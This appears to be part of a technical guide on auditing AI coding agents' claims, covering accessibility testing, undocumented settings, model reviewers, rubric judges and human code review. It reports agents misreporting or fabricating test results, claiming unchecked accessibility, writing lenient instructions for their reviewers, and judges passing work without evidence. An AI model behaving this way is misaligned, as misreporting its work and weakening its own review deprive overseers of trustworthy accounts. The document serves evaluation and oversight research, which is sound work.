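Developers usually measure a website's accessibility against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, version 2.2 has 13 guidelines under four principles: content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each guideline has testable success criteria at level A, AA or AAA. A site that meets one level also meets all the criteria of the levels below it, as arc42's *WCAG 2.2* explains. The claim "The form is accessible" is much easier to check if the auditor first adds a version and a level, such as WCAG 2.2 AA.

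Scanners like axe apply fixed rules to a page's code and are good at finding unlabeled fields and text with too little contrast. Other barriers appear only when somebody uses the page. Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud, and move around with the keyboard. The element that will respond to the next key press has the focus, and a user who loses track of it no longer knows where they are on the page.

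| Part of the page | What a scan can confirm | What somebody has to try or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Form field | It has a label | The label explains what to enter |
| Image | It has a text description | The description conveys what the image is for |
| Controls | They can receive focus | Focus moves in a sensible order and stays visible |
| Dialog | Its code identifies it as a dialog and gives it a name | Focus moves into it when it opens and returns when it closes |
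| Error message | Its text has enough contrast | The screen reader announces it when it appears |

*Flow-A11y* (Fliti, Kokorina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page for searching US national parks. A scanner run when the page loads can confirm that the search form has a label. It can't check whether a keyboard user can move through the list of matching parks, because that list doesn't exist until someone searches.

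### How many barriers scanners find

Published estimates of how much automated accessibility testing can find vary widely, mostly because they count different things. The best-known figure comes from Deque, the company that makes axe. Its *Semi Automated Accessibility Testing Coverage Report* estimates that automated tests could find 57.38% of nearly 300,000 issues on more than 13,000 pages. This figure counts every occurrence of a problem, so 200 captions with too little contrast count as 200 issues that a scanner can find, while an error message that screen readers don't announce counts as one issue that it can't.

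Roselli (2022), in *What Does X% of Issues Mean?*, relays an objection from Steve Faulkner, another accessibility specialist, that many of the issues the scanner found breached a criterion about badly formed code, which WCAG 2.2 no longer includes. Without those issues, the share it found falls to roughly 30%.

Counting criteria instead of occurrences gives a lower figure. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which widely used scanners together covered only a sixth of the WCAG criteria. In *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews*, Roselli (2023) found about seven and a half times as many issues by hand as the best free tool did, though nobody checked his review and he admits he may have been overzealous.

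An overall share is little help in judging claim F, because scanners detect some barriers far better than others. Zhong and colleagues tested several kinds of checker on ten criteria that often require manual or interactive testing, using 197 elements that accessibility specialists had labelled on 54 real web pages. The existing checkers detected almost nothing in the group of criteria that includes error messages and status messages. *ScreenAudit* (2025) cites a similar gap on mobile websites and apps, where blind and partially sighted people encountered 40 kinds of problem and automated checkers detected four.

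Newer tools try to close this gap by operating the page. In Zhong and colleagues' system, a language model follows written criteria, presses keys and reads the output of a simulated screen reader. The system was accurate in what it reported, with 93.1% of its reports correct. It found 79.0% of the labelled errors overall, but only half of those involving error messages and similar feedback.

*A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses no language model during testing. It presses keys at random and checks the results against fixed rules, such as requiring focus to move inside a dialog when it opens. On 31 test websites it reported 309 failures, of which the researchers confirmed 274. The system by Fliti and colleagues was less reliable, as only 41.4% of the failures it reported were real. An auditor can use such tools to find problems quickly, but a clean result wouldn't settle claim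 F.

### Accessibility of websites written by agents

Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, had Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode build 90 websites with four models. The three projects were a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. A script worked through each finished site as a user would, and three scanners examined the page at several points during the run.

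On average, each of the 90 sites had 80 elements with accessibility violations. Every site had text with too little contrast, 58 had controls whose name or function the code didn't properly identify, and 22 had parts that keyboard users couldn't operate. The agents had little trouble making the sites work, since 80 of them passed every functional test.

The study had no human-built sites for comparison, and Huq and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote slightly more accessible code than people. Valid code can still be inaccessible. In one test listed in *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), 96% of the code from ChatGPT 3.5, a much older model, was valid, but only 56% was compatible with screen readers.

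The trajectories are useful for judging claims like F. The agent mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning, but no agent performed a check aimed at accessibility in any of the 90 runs. An auditor who searches a trajectory for the word "accessibility" may therefore find many statements of intent but no evidence that the agent checked it.

Huq and colleagues then repeated 24 of the builds with an accessibility skill, a file of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. They scored each site out of 100, giving equal weight to the share of faulty elements and the share of criteria violated. The average score rose from 88.1 to 92.1, but no site became free of violations. With this skill, the agent ran an accessibility check in only 11 of the 24 builds. A second skill, with scripts for measuring contrast, led to checks in 19 of 24 builds and cut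 the share of elements with poor contrast from 12.5% to 4.0%.

Accessibility repairs can also break other things. With the general skill, the average functional score fell from 97.4 to 78.4. Some agents gave buttons longer hidden names that no longer contained the visible wording, which can stop people from operating a button by saying the words they see on it. After an agent repairs accessibility problems, the auditor should rerun the functional tests and the scan.

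Three blind testers also tried one site from each project, before and after the general skill. The table shows the versions built without it.

| Site | Faulty elements found by the scanners | Problems reported by each tester |
|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4, 2 and 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 10, 7 and 5 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2, 2 and 3 |

The travel journal gave the testers the least trouble even though it had the most faulty elements. Low contrast may explain part of this, since it doesn't affect someone who listens to the page. Three testers are too few for firm conclusions, but the results are a good reason not to measure a site's usability by its number of violations.

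### The verdict on claim F

In the invented example, axe finds no violation on the reset form. The email field has a label, the button has a name and the contrast is sufficient. The auditor then turns on a screen reader, types the incomplete address "anna@" and presses Enter. The message "Enter a complete email address." appears in red below the field. The screen reader doesn't announce it, so a blind user might wait for an email that the server will never send.

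The form would probably have worked better if the agent had written less code. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.1 Error Identification (Level A)*, a browser's built-in check blocks an invalid form and generally returns the focus to the faulty field, and most screen readers then announce the error. The agent had switched off this check so that it could show a message in the application's own style:

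```
<!-- The agent's version -->
<p class="error">Enter a complete email address.</p>

<!-- A version that tells the screen reader to announce the message -->
<p class="error" role="alert">Enter a complete email address.</p>
```

The scanner checked the form as it loaded, when the page had no message. A second scan with the message showing would have found an ordinary paragraph, which breaks no rule.

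The form meets the level A criterion on errors, which requires the message to be in text, but fails criterion 4.1.3, at level AA. W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* explains that the code has to identify a status message so that a screen reader can present it without moving the focus. Nothing in the code identifies the agent's paragraph as a status message. One exception is an error in a dialog that takes the focus, which doesn't count as a status message, according to W3C's *status messages*, because the screen reader announces the dialog anyway.

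Specialists sometimes disagree about borderline cases. In WebAIM's *E-mail List Archives*, one practitioner doubted whether an unannounced error below a set of date fields strictly breaks the criterion. The auditor can judge claim F without resolving that debate. The agent reported that people with disabilities can use the form, but a blind person who mistypes an address gets no sign that anything went wrong. This contradicts both claim F and the accessibility row of the audit table, which includes error messages.

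The auditor should record both results: "axe found no violations on the loaded form. The screen reader did not announce the error for an incomplete address."

Finding `role="alert"` in the diff would not have been enough to support the claim. According to *Coral* (2026), screen readers don't always convey changes coherently, even when a page includes the markup for announcing them. After the developer repairs the message, somebody has to test the form with a screen reader again.

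### A setting that nobody documented

The password-reset feature needs a new environment variable, a named setting that the person installing the software defines outside the code. This variable, `RESET_BASE_URL`, holds the application's public address, which the agent's code puts at the start of every reset link. If nobody has set it, the code uses `http://localhost:3000` instead, and "localhost" refers to whichever computer someone opens the link on.

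The auditor's earlier tests didn't reveal this because the server and the browser were on the same machine, where the default address works. On a real server, each user would get a link to their own computer.

None of the agent's six claims mentions the variable, so checking them one by one would never lead the auditor to it. Claim B is false, but for a different reason.

The audit reveals the problem because the auditor declared documentation as a dimension. Under the audit table, a person new to the project must install the application by following its instructions. This person installs it on a separate server, sets every variable the instructions list, requests a reset and receives a link that doesn't open. The verdict for the documentation row is "contradicted".

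An auditor can also find new variables by searching the diff, with A as the main version and B as the agent's branch:

```
git diff A...B | grep '^+' | grep -o 'process\.env\.[A-Z_]*'
git grep RESET_BASE_URL B -- '*.md'
```

The first command lists the variables that the new code reads. The second searches the project's documentation files for this variable and finds no matches.

Liu and colleagues found in agents' trajectories that some missed settings like this because they dismissed a configuration option or a credential setting as an implementation detail based on where it appeared in the code. Others searched the documentation for the feature, found nothing, and concluded that the project had left it out on purpose.

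An auditor can't tell from a search whether a variable belongs in the documentation. Liu and colleagues estimate that about six in seven routine pull requests need no documentation update. A variable that only the test suite reads can usually stay undocumented, but `RESET_BASE_URL` has to be in the installation instructions because only the person installing the application knows its public address.

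## Using a second model as the auditor

Tracing every route and searching every page of documentation takes a person hours. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly have one agent write code and another review it. But the second model's review isn't necessarily independent, because it may share the first model's mistakes or base its verdict on the first model's account of the work.

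### Four kinds of independence

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes a reviewer that hasn't seen the original conversation from a reviewer that is a different model. For an audit, it also matters who gathers the evidence and whether the reviewer gains anything by approving the work.

| Kind of independence | Error it removes | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh context | The reviewer continues a conversation in which it has already defended its choices | Gaps in the model's knowledge, which a new session doesn't fill |
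| A different model | Mistakes peculiar to one model's training | Mistakes that both models make, and a misleading report that both have read |
| Evidence gathered by the auditor | Filtered, outdated or invented output from the working agent | A misreading of the request, or a badly designed test |
| No reward for approval | Pressure to pass the work so that the task can end | Honest mistakes |

Claim D of the password-reset report shows why the choice of model isn't enough. A fresh session of the same model or a model from another company could read the agent's passing test and approve the claim. Only a request to the submission endpoint revealed the fault.

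A reward for approval can be informal, as when an agent can't finish until its reviewer approves. The developer should write the reviewer's instructions, because the agents that Greenblatt used sometimes wrote lenient ones. If the reviewer is penalised only for missed faults, it can avoid penalties by rejecting everything. None of the experiments below varied the reviewer's reward, so they don't measure its effect.

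### Reviewing one's own work and another model's

Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude reviewed them in the original session and in fresh ones, and three models from other companies reviewed them too. Claude's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a fresh one, which is not a significant difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than Claude in a fresh session.

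Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Both found 41.2% of the errors that either found, compared with a 52.2% overlap between separate sessions of Claude. Together, one review by each model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh sessions of Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair's lead over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was not significant, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing itself.

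Song's records also show why an auditor needs raw output. The Claude Code session that ran the same-model reviews wrote up their results without keeping the original text. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Song excluded that run and describes the remaining same-model records as unverified.

Xiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and then review the solutions. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft solution, couldn't run anything, and had to return a final program.

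| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before review | Pass rate after review | Programs repaired | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's work, not the reverse. But Claude working alone passed slightly more problems than the recommended pair, at about half the cost ($0.23 per problem instead of $0.44). The reviewer's ability seems to matter more than whether it is a different model from the writer. The reviewer should also report its findings instead of rewriting the program, so that it can't break working code.

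Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. Song cites 2024 research that found it, but neither experiment measures it directly. GPT-5.5 did at least change its own work, repairing 21 of its 33 failed programs.

Kim and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind *LEDGER*, provide better recent evidence that different models tend to make the same errors. Song cites their analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the 60% figure doesn't carry over to code review, but the analysis is a good reason not to treat agreement between two strong models as two separate confirmations.

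### Reviewers that approve or reject too much

A reviewer also has to tell good work from bad. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested this with pairs of implementations that the same model had written for the same request, one correct and one wrong. Ten models each reviewed 1,090 pairs.

The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The models distinguished between the two implementations in only 4% to 19% of pairs. The study also reports Youden's $J$, which here is

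$$J = r_{\text{wrong}} - r_{\text{correct}}$$

where $r_{\text{wrong}}$ is the share of wrong implementations that the reviewer rejects and $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of correct ones that it rejects. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that ignores the code scores 0. No model scored above 0.15. A reviewer that rejected half of the correct implementations would therefore have rejected at most 65% of the wrong ones.

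These results apply to reviewers given the same information as those in the study, and reviewers with more evidence might do better. But given these results, another model's approval is very weak support for a claim. An auditor who uses a reviewing model needs to know how often it approves faulty work and how often it rejects good work.

### Writing criteria before judging the patch

A reviewer can get more information from the repository. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had one model turn the request and the existing code into a rubric that another model then applied. The paper appeared in January 2026 and comes from Scale AI, the company behind *SWE Atlas*. The method has five steps:

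1. An agent receives the task description and the repository as it was before the change. It searches the files and reads the relevant code.
2. It writes short criteria in four groups: scope (which parts of the code change), specification (whether the change does what the request asks), integrity (no weakened tests or unrelated changes) and runtime behaviour.
3. It gives each criterion a weight from 1 ("nice to have") to 3 ("must have").
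4. A judge, which is another model, receives the task description, the patch and the criteria. It marks each criterion as met or unmet without running the code.
5. A program calculates the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the patch meets that criterion and 0 if not. The judge's input excludes the trajectory, because earlier research found that an agent's recorded reasoning can unduly influence the verdict.

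A short rubric for the password-reset feature might produce these results:

| Group | Criterion | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The existing mail module still reports delivery errors | 2 | No |
| Specification | New links have a lifetime of 30 minutes | 3 | Yes |
| Specification | The code that changes a password refuses an expired token | 3 | No |
| Integrity | The patch does not weaken any existing test | 2 | Yes |
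| Runtime | The server refuses a token that someone has already used | 3 | Yes |

The score is 8/13, or about 0.62. For an audit, the two unmet criteria are more useful than the score because each identifies a fault to confirm. An agent could write the first criterion only after reading the repository and finding that invoices go through the same mail module.

### How well rubrics identify good patches

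Raghavendra and colleagues tested the method on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Two small models each produced 16 patches per task, and each selection method picked one. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's tests.

| Selection method | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
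| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A model's direct judgement of each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | **40.6%** | **54.2%** |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric beat direct judgement by 3.5 percentage points on Qwen3-32B's patches and by 4.0 on the other set. When the model wrote its criteria without reading the repository, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points respectively. This eliminated the whole lead on Qwen3-32B's patches, so much of the benefit there came from reading the code. The rubrics also beat tests that the same model had written, but this doesn't show that reading code is better than running it, because generated tests help only if they run and can tell one patch from another. Combining rubrics and tests worked better than either alone.

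Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classified 54% of the criteria failures as useful warnings, such as an unhandled edge case, and 46% as overly specific, redundant or otherwise unhelpful. An unmet criterion therefore needs to be checked against the request, just as a failed hidden test does.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, November 2026) applied a modified version to 7,291 patches from 15 coding systems. The judge did not see the weights, and the criteria were supposed to allow any correct solution. Within a task, a patch that passed the tests had a 0.826 probability of scoring higher than one that failed, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Ranking the systems by the average score of their failed patches gave nearly the same order as ranking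 them by number of tasks solved, with a correlation of 0.968.

The score is much better for comparing systems than for judging a single pull request. Of the patches that failed the tests, 17.9% scored at least as high as the average passing patch. One scored 0.943 although a malformed line prevented the software from loading. In another task, four patches changed a setting in effectively the same way. Three scored 0.76 and the fourth 0.24, because the judge gave different verdicts on the same criteria.

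Low scores can reveal faults that tests miss. One patch for Django, a web framework, passed its tests but removed behaviour that developers rely on when they explicitly set a sort order. One criterion covered this behaviour, and the patch scored 0.083, although some of the other criteria it failed were doubtful.

Gerek and colleagues compare rubrics with direct judgement by cost and inputs but not by accuracy, so their study can't show how much the criteria improve accuracy. Writing a new rubric for the same task changed scores about four times as much as repeating the judgement with the old one, so auditors should use the same rubric when they compare two versions of a patch. Neither study gave the judge a work report. An auditor can use a rubric to fill in the request row of the audit table and find unreported changes, but someone still has to compare the results with the agent's claims.

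### Auditing the judges in UserSWE

When a model decides whether a task is finished, its verdict needs an audit too. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) tests 11 coding agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks in which a simulated user gradually reveals the problem. A program runs the tests after every turn. One model, the Judge, writes a verdict based on the results, and a second model from another company, the Reviewer, can rewrite the verdict before it takes effect. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol swap these roles between tasks.

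The Reviewers rewrote 40.9% of the Judges' decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of those it reviewed and Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%. The difference fits the strict and lenient behaviour in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, but Opus 5 may also have made more mistakes as a Judge. A rewrite isn't necessarily a correction, so the rates don't show which model was right.

Wu and colleagues don't let a model overrule a failed test by argument alone. In one task, the original test looked for a battery function under the developers' name for it, but the agent had named it differently. In such cases, the Judge can propose a rewritten test, which must fail on the original code and pass on the agent's code without breaking any other test. The Reviewer then decides whether the new test still checks the requested behaviour. The system granted 51.2% of these requests. Of the 62 it refused, 47 failed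 when the program ran the tests on the agent's code.

After the runs, an audit agent goes through a list of 13 conditions:

| What the item concerns | Conditions to flag |
|---|---|
| The coding agent | It used a task-specific answer from the web; it used a later fix from the local Git history; it fabricated or misreported a test result |
| The task materials | Hidden tests reached the agent; the prompt revealed the original issue; the word "issue" appeared but was harmless |
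| The test environment | The Judge reported that it could not run the official tests; the connection to the tests produced no reliable result |
| The Judge | It replaced the official test command with its own; it awarded a pass without a trustworthy test run |
| The Reviewer | It decided without evidence, exceeded its role or was unavailable |
| Other | A rewritten test replaced a failed one; any other unusual behaviour |

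The list separates a coding agent that invents a test result (`model_fake_tests`) from a Judge that awards a pass without a test result (`fabricated_pass`). If an audit recorded both as "false pass", its developers wouldn't know whether to distrust the agent or the evaluation.

The audit marks a score as untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the final verdict. A test that Wu and colleagues' procedure has properly replaced doesn't count as such a change. If the system blocks an attempt to look up the answer, for example, the audit can record the attempt and keep the score.

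People still have to maintain the list. The audit agent can apply the existing rules to every run, but Wu and colleagues read trajectories after each batch of evaluations to add rules for new kinds of failure. This takes about one person-day per batch.

An audit agent probably handles some of these items better than others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared the majority verdicts of three people on 200 agent runs with those of three models. The models agreed closely with people about which files an agent had read and whether it had damaged its environment. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking all its actions through a long log.

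### What sways a judge

The language models Advani tested relied on confident closing messages when they looked for false claims of success. He tried several remedies and scored them on the same measure as before, where guessing gives 0.5. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.64 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.57 to 0.55. A checklist of five completion criteria left Sonnet's score unchanged. In AppWorld, where the agents wrote no closing message, the judges treated long sequences of actions as a sign of success instead.

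When Advani compared failed runs, the judges were also more confident of failure when the agent admitted failing than when it claimed success. The judges were older models that read transcripts without inspecting the final database, so current auditors may score higher.

A judge that inspects the evidence can still be swayed by what it is told about the outcome. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judging agent checked whether another agent had organised some files and confirmed that all 21 had moved. The researchers then told it, falsely, that an expert had found the task unsuccessful. The judge again confirmed that the files had moved, but it declared a requirement unmet, based on an interpretation it called "debatable", and scored the run at 45%. A work report also tells the judge how the task ended, so it could plausibly bias the judge towards approval.

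An auditor that takes its criteria from the report can also make them too weak. For claim E, it might require only that "the code contains a function that limits requests". The password-reset patch meets that criterion even though no route uses `limitRequests`. Raghavendra et al. and Gerek et al. both have the agent write its criteria before it sees any patch, which prevents this kind of copying.

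Finally, an auditing model may overstate its own work. The misleading reports in OverclaimBench came from agents asked to review files, so an auditor's claim that it checked every changed file needs as much evidence as the same claim from a coding agent.

### Remedies and how well they work

Researchers have used most of the available remedies, but they have measured the separate effect of only a few.

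| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Hide the agent's closing message | Advani tested it and found small, inconsistent gains |
| Write criteria from the request and repository before seeing the patch | Raghavendra and colleagues tested it against other selection methods, and it did best |
| Add a reviewer from another company | Song found more errors than with two reviews by Claude, but could not separate the effect from the reviewer's ability |
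| Give credit only for tests that a program has run | Wu and colleagues use it, without a comparison |
| Require evidence for every verdict | FaithDetector and *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* use it, without isolating its effect |
| Measure what the auditor opened | OverclaimBench measured coverage, but did not test whether such a check improves an audit |

To blind the auditor to the report, the developer first gives it only the request and the delivered repository. The auditor writes its criteria, gathers evidence and records its verdicts. It then receives the report and compares each claim with what it recorded. If it changes a verdict after reading the report, it should cite new evidence rather than the agent's wording.

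Each verdict should cite a line of code or a piece of test output. A program can confirm that a cited line exists, but not that it supports the verdict. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* also requires its three judges to flag uncertain verdicts and to distinguish tests the agent planned from tests it ran. Another reviewer resolves their disagreements. It sees the judges under anonymous labels and must not decide by majority alone.

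A search of the auditor's own log, like the one Smyth and colleagues used in OverclaimBench, can show which files it opened. If a criterion depends on a file that the auditor never opened, the verdict on that criterion goes back to "not checked". This catches skipped files but not careless reading.

A developer can test the auditor for careless reading with paired implementations like those in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. The developer gives the auditor the delivered password-reset feature in one session and the copy with `limitRequests` connected in another, without saying which is which. If the auditor approves the request limit in both or rejects it in both, its verdict on claim E is worthless.

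## Human review after the automated checks

After the tests, scans and auditing models have finished, a person still has to decide whether to merge the agent's work. Reviewers reject a lot of code that has passed its tests, but they disagree with each other and have limited time.

### Patches that pass the tests

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. According to *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

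The "roughly half" figure is adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

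The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 55% to 81%, so the approval rate of the model with 34% could be between 42% and 62% of the human rate. The maintainers also rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of their objections were probably minor.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

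- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't solve the reported problem, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch solves the problem but damages something else.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose or ignores the project's standards.

The first two reasons can make a work report false, for example if the agent wrote that it had fixed the issue. Poor code quality usually doesn't, because the agent can still truthfully say that the code works. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the gain was in patches that maintainers rejected for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

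METR told the maintainers in its study to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. But each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for later ones such as Claude Opus 5.

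### Agents and engineers auditing the same tasks

People can also review the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and marked 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways:

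| | Agents with a final human decision | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedure** | Several Codex agents investigated each task and could run its tests. A researcher read their summaries and decided. | Five engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view before they could consult the filter's analysis. |
| **Tasks judged broken** | 200 (27.4% of all 731) | 249 (34.1%) |
| **Tasks whose main fault was tests that check too little** | 4.1% | 9.4% |

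The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which let an incomplete fix pass. These are the most dangerous faulty tests for someone auditing a work report, because they make a false claim of completion look true. The other faults were tests that require details missing from the instructions, instructions that omit requirements, and instructions that point to the wrong behaviour.

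The engineers' higher count doesn't prove they were more accurate, because nobody independently established which tasks were broken. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that the filter had marked, so neither could find a broken task among the other 445. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it.

The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Passes on broken tasks are poor evidence that the software did what the instructions asked.

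### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

In everyday projects, maintainers rarely explain why they reject a pull request. Three studies looked for the reasons in the AIDev collection. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 rejected pull requests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) examined the discussions of 545 rejected pull requests by agents and 109 by people. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents.

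| Reason for rejection | Ehsani and colleagues | Peralta and colleagues | Nakashima and colleagues (agents only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review, or no visible reason | 38% | 33.1% | 69.0% |
| Duplicate, or replaced by other work | 23% | Included in the 31.2% closed for workflow reasons | 9.2% |
| Faulty or incomplete code | 22% | 35.7% | 1.1% |

Much of the variation comes from what each study counted as a reason. Nakashima and colleagues looked for one in the discussion, so a pull request closed without comment after its tests failed would count as unexplained. The other two studies also used the test results. Peralta and colleagues excluded pull requests with no human comments, which lowers their share of unexplained rejections.

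Of the rejected human pull requests, 62.4% had no explanation either, so unexplained rejections aren't specific to agents' work. Agents and people were equally likely (1.8%) to have sent their changes to the wrong branch or repository, the mistake that caused the misdirected merge in Yang and colleagues' collection.

Working out why a pull request failed takes time. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 person-hours on 326 unmerged bug fixes, or roughly 18 minutes each, to identify 12 reasons they weren't merged.

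An auditor often learns just as little from a merge. Peralta and colleagues also examined 364 merged pull requests by agents. In 79.1% they found no reviewer feedback that led to a revision and no commits by a reviewer. A reviewer may have read every line of these and had nothing to add, or may have merged them without looking, so an auditor can't treat a merge as proof that somebody checked the agent's claims. Reviewers had visibly contributed to another 15.4%, usually by asking for or adding missing tests, or by correcting configuration and project conventions.

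### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and drafted a plan with the agent. They also split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to be completely hands-off, because an agent would make a technical decision in one part of a project and forget it hours later.

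For the review afterwards, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an account of what it did.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists and function names for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

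Each shortcut replaces evidence with something easier to read. A plan can't show that the agent followed it, and a summary is part of the report being audited. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can inspect everything an agent produces. One developer argued that people could ignore the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. But this only works if the tests cover everything requested, and somebody has to read both the request and the tests to check that.

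The interviews show which shortcuts developers use but not how many faults they miss as a result. Developers who know less about agents may also find oversight harder.

### Time and attention

Agents produce pull requests faster than projects gain reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as the share of pull requests written by AI rose to about 90%. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

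Developers later reverted changes at a stable rate, which is some evidence that the company could replace part of its human review without obvious harm. But developers revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault, and a fault such as an endpoint that accepts expired tokens could go unnoticed for years.

Automated reviewers can also add to people's work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each one. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 60.7% saw low-effort pull requests from newcomers as a problem.

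Evidence that AI-written code receives less human review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the projects it studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by a second person was typically 8.1 percentage points lower when there were traces of AI use. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI, projects closed most of their pull requests without an explicit review. Among these pull requests, those from contributors with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for work by people alone.

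Large diffs make the shortage of time worse. One maintainer quoted by Ehsani and colleagues wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". But size only weakly predicted rejection in their data. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58.5% of the time, ignoring ties.

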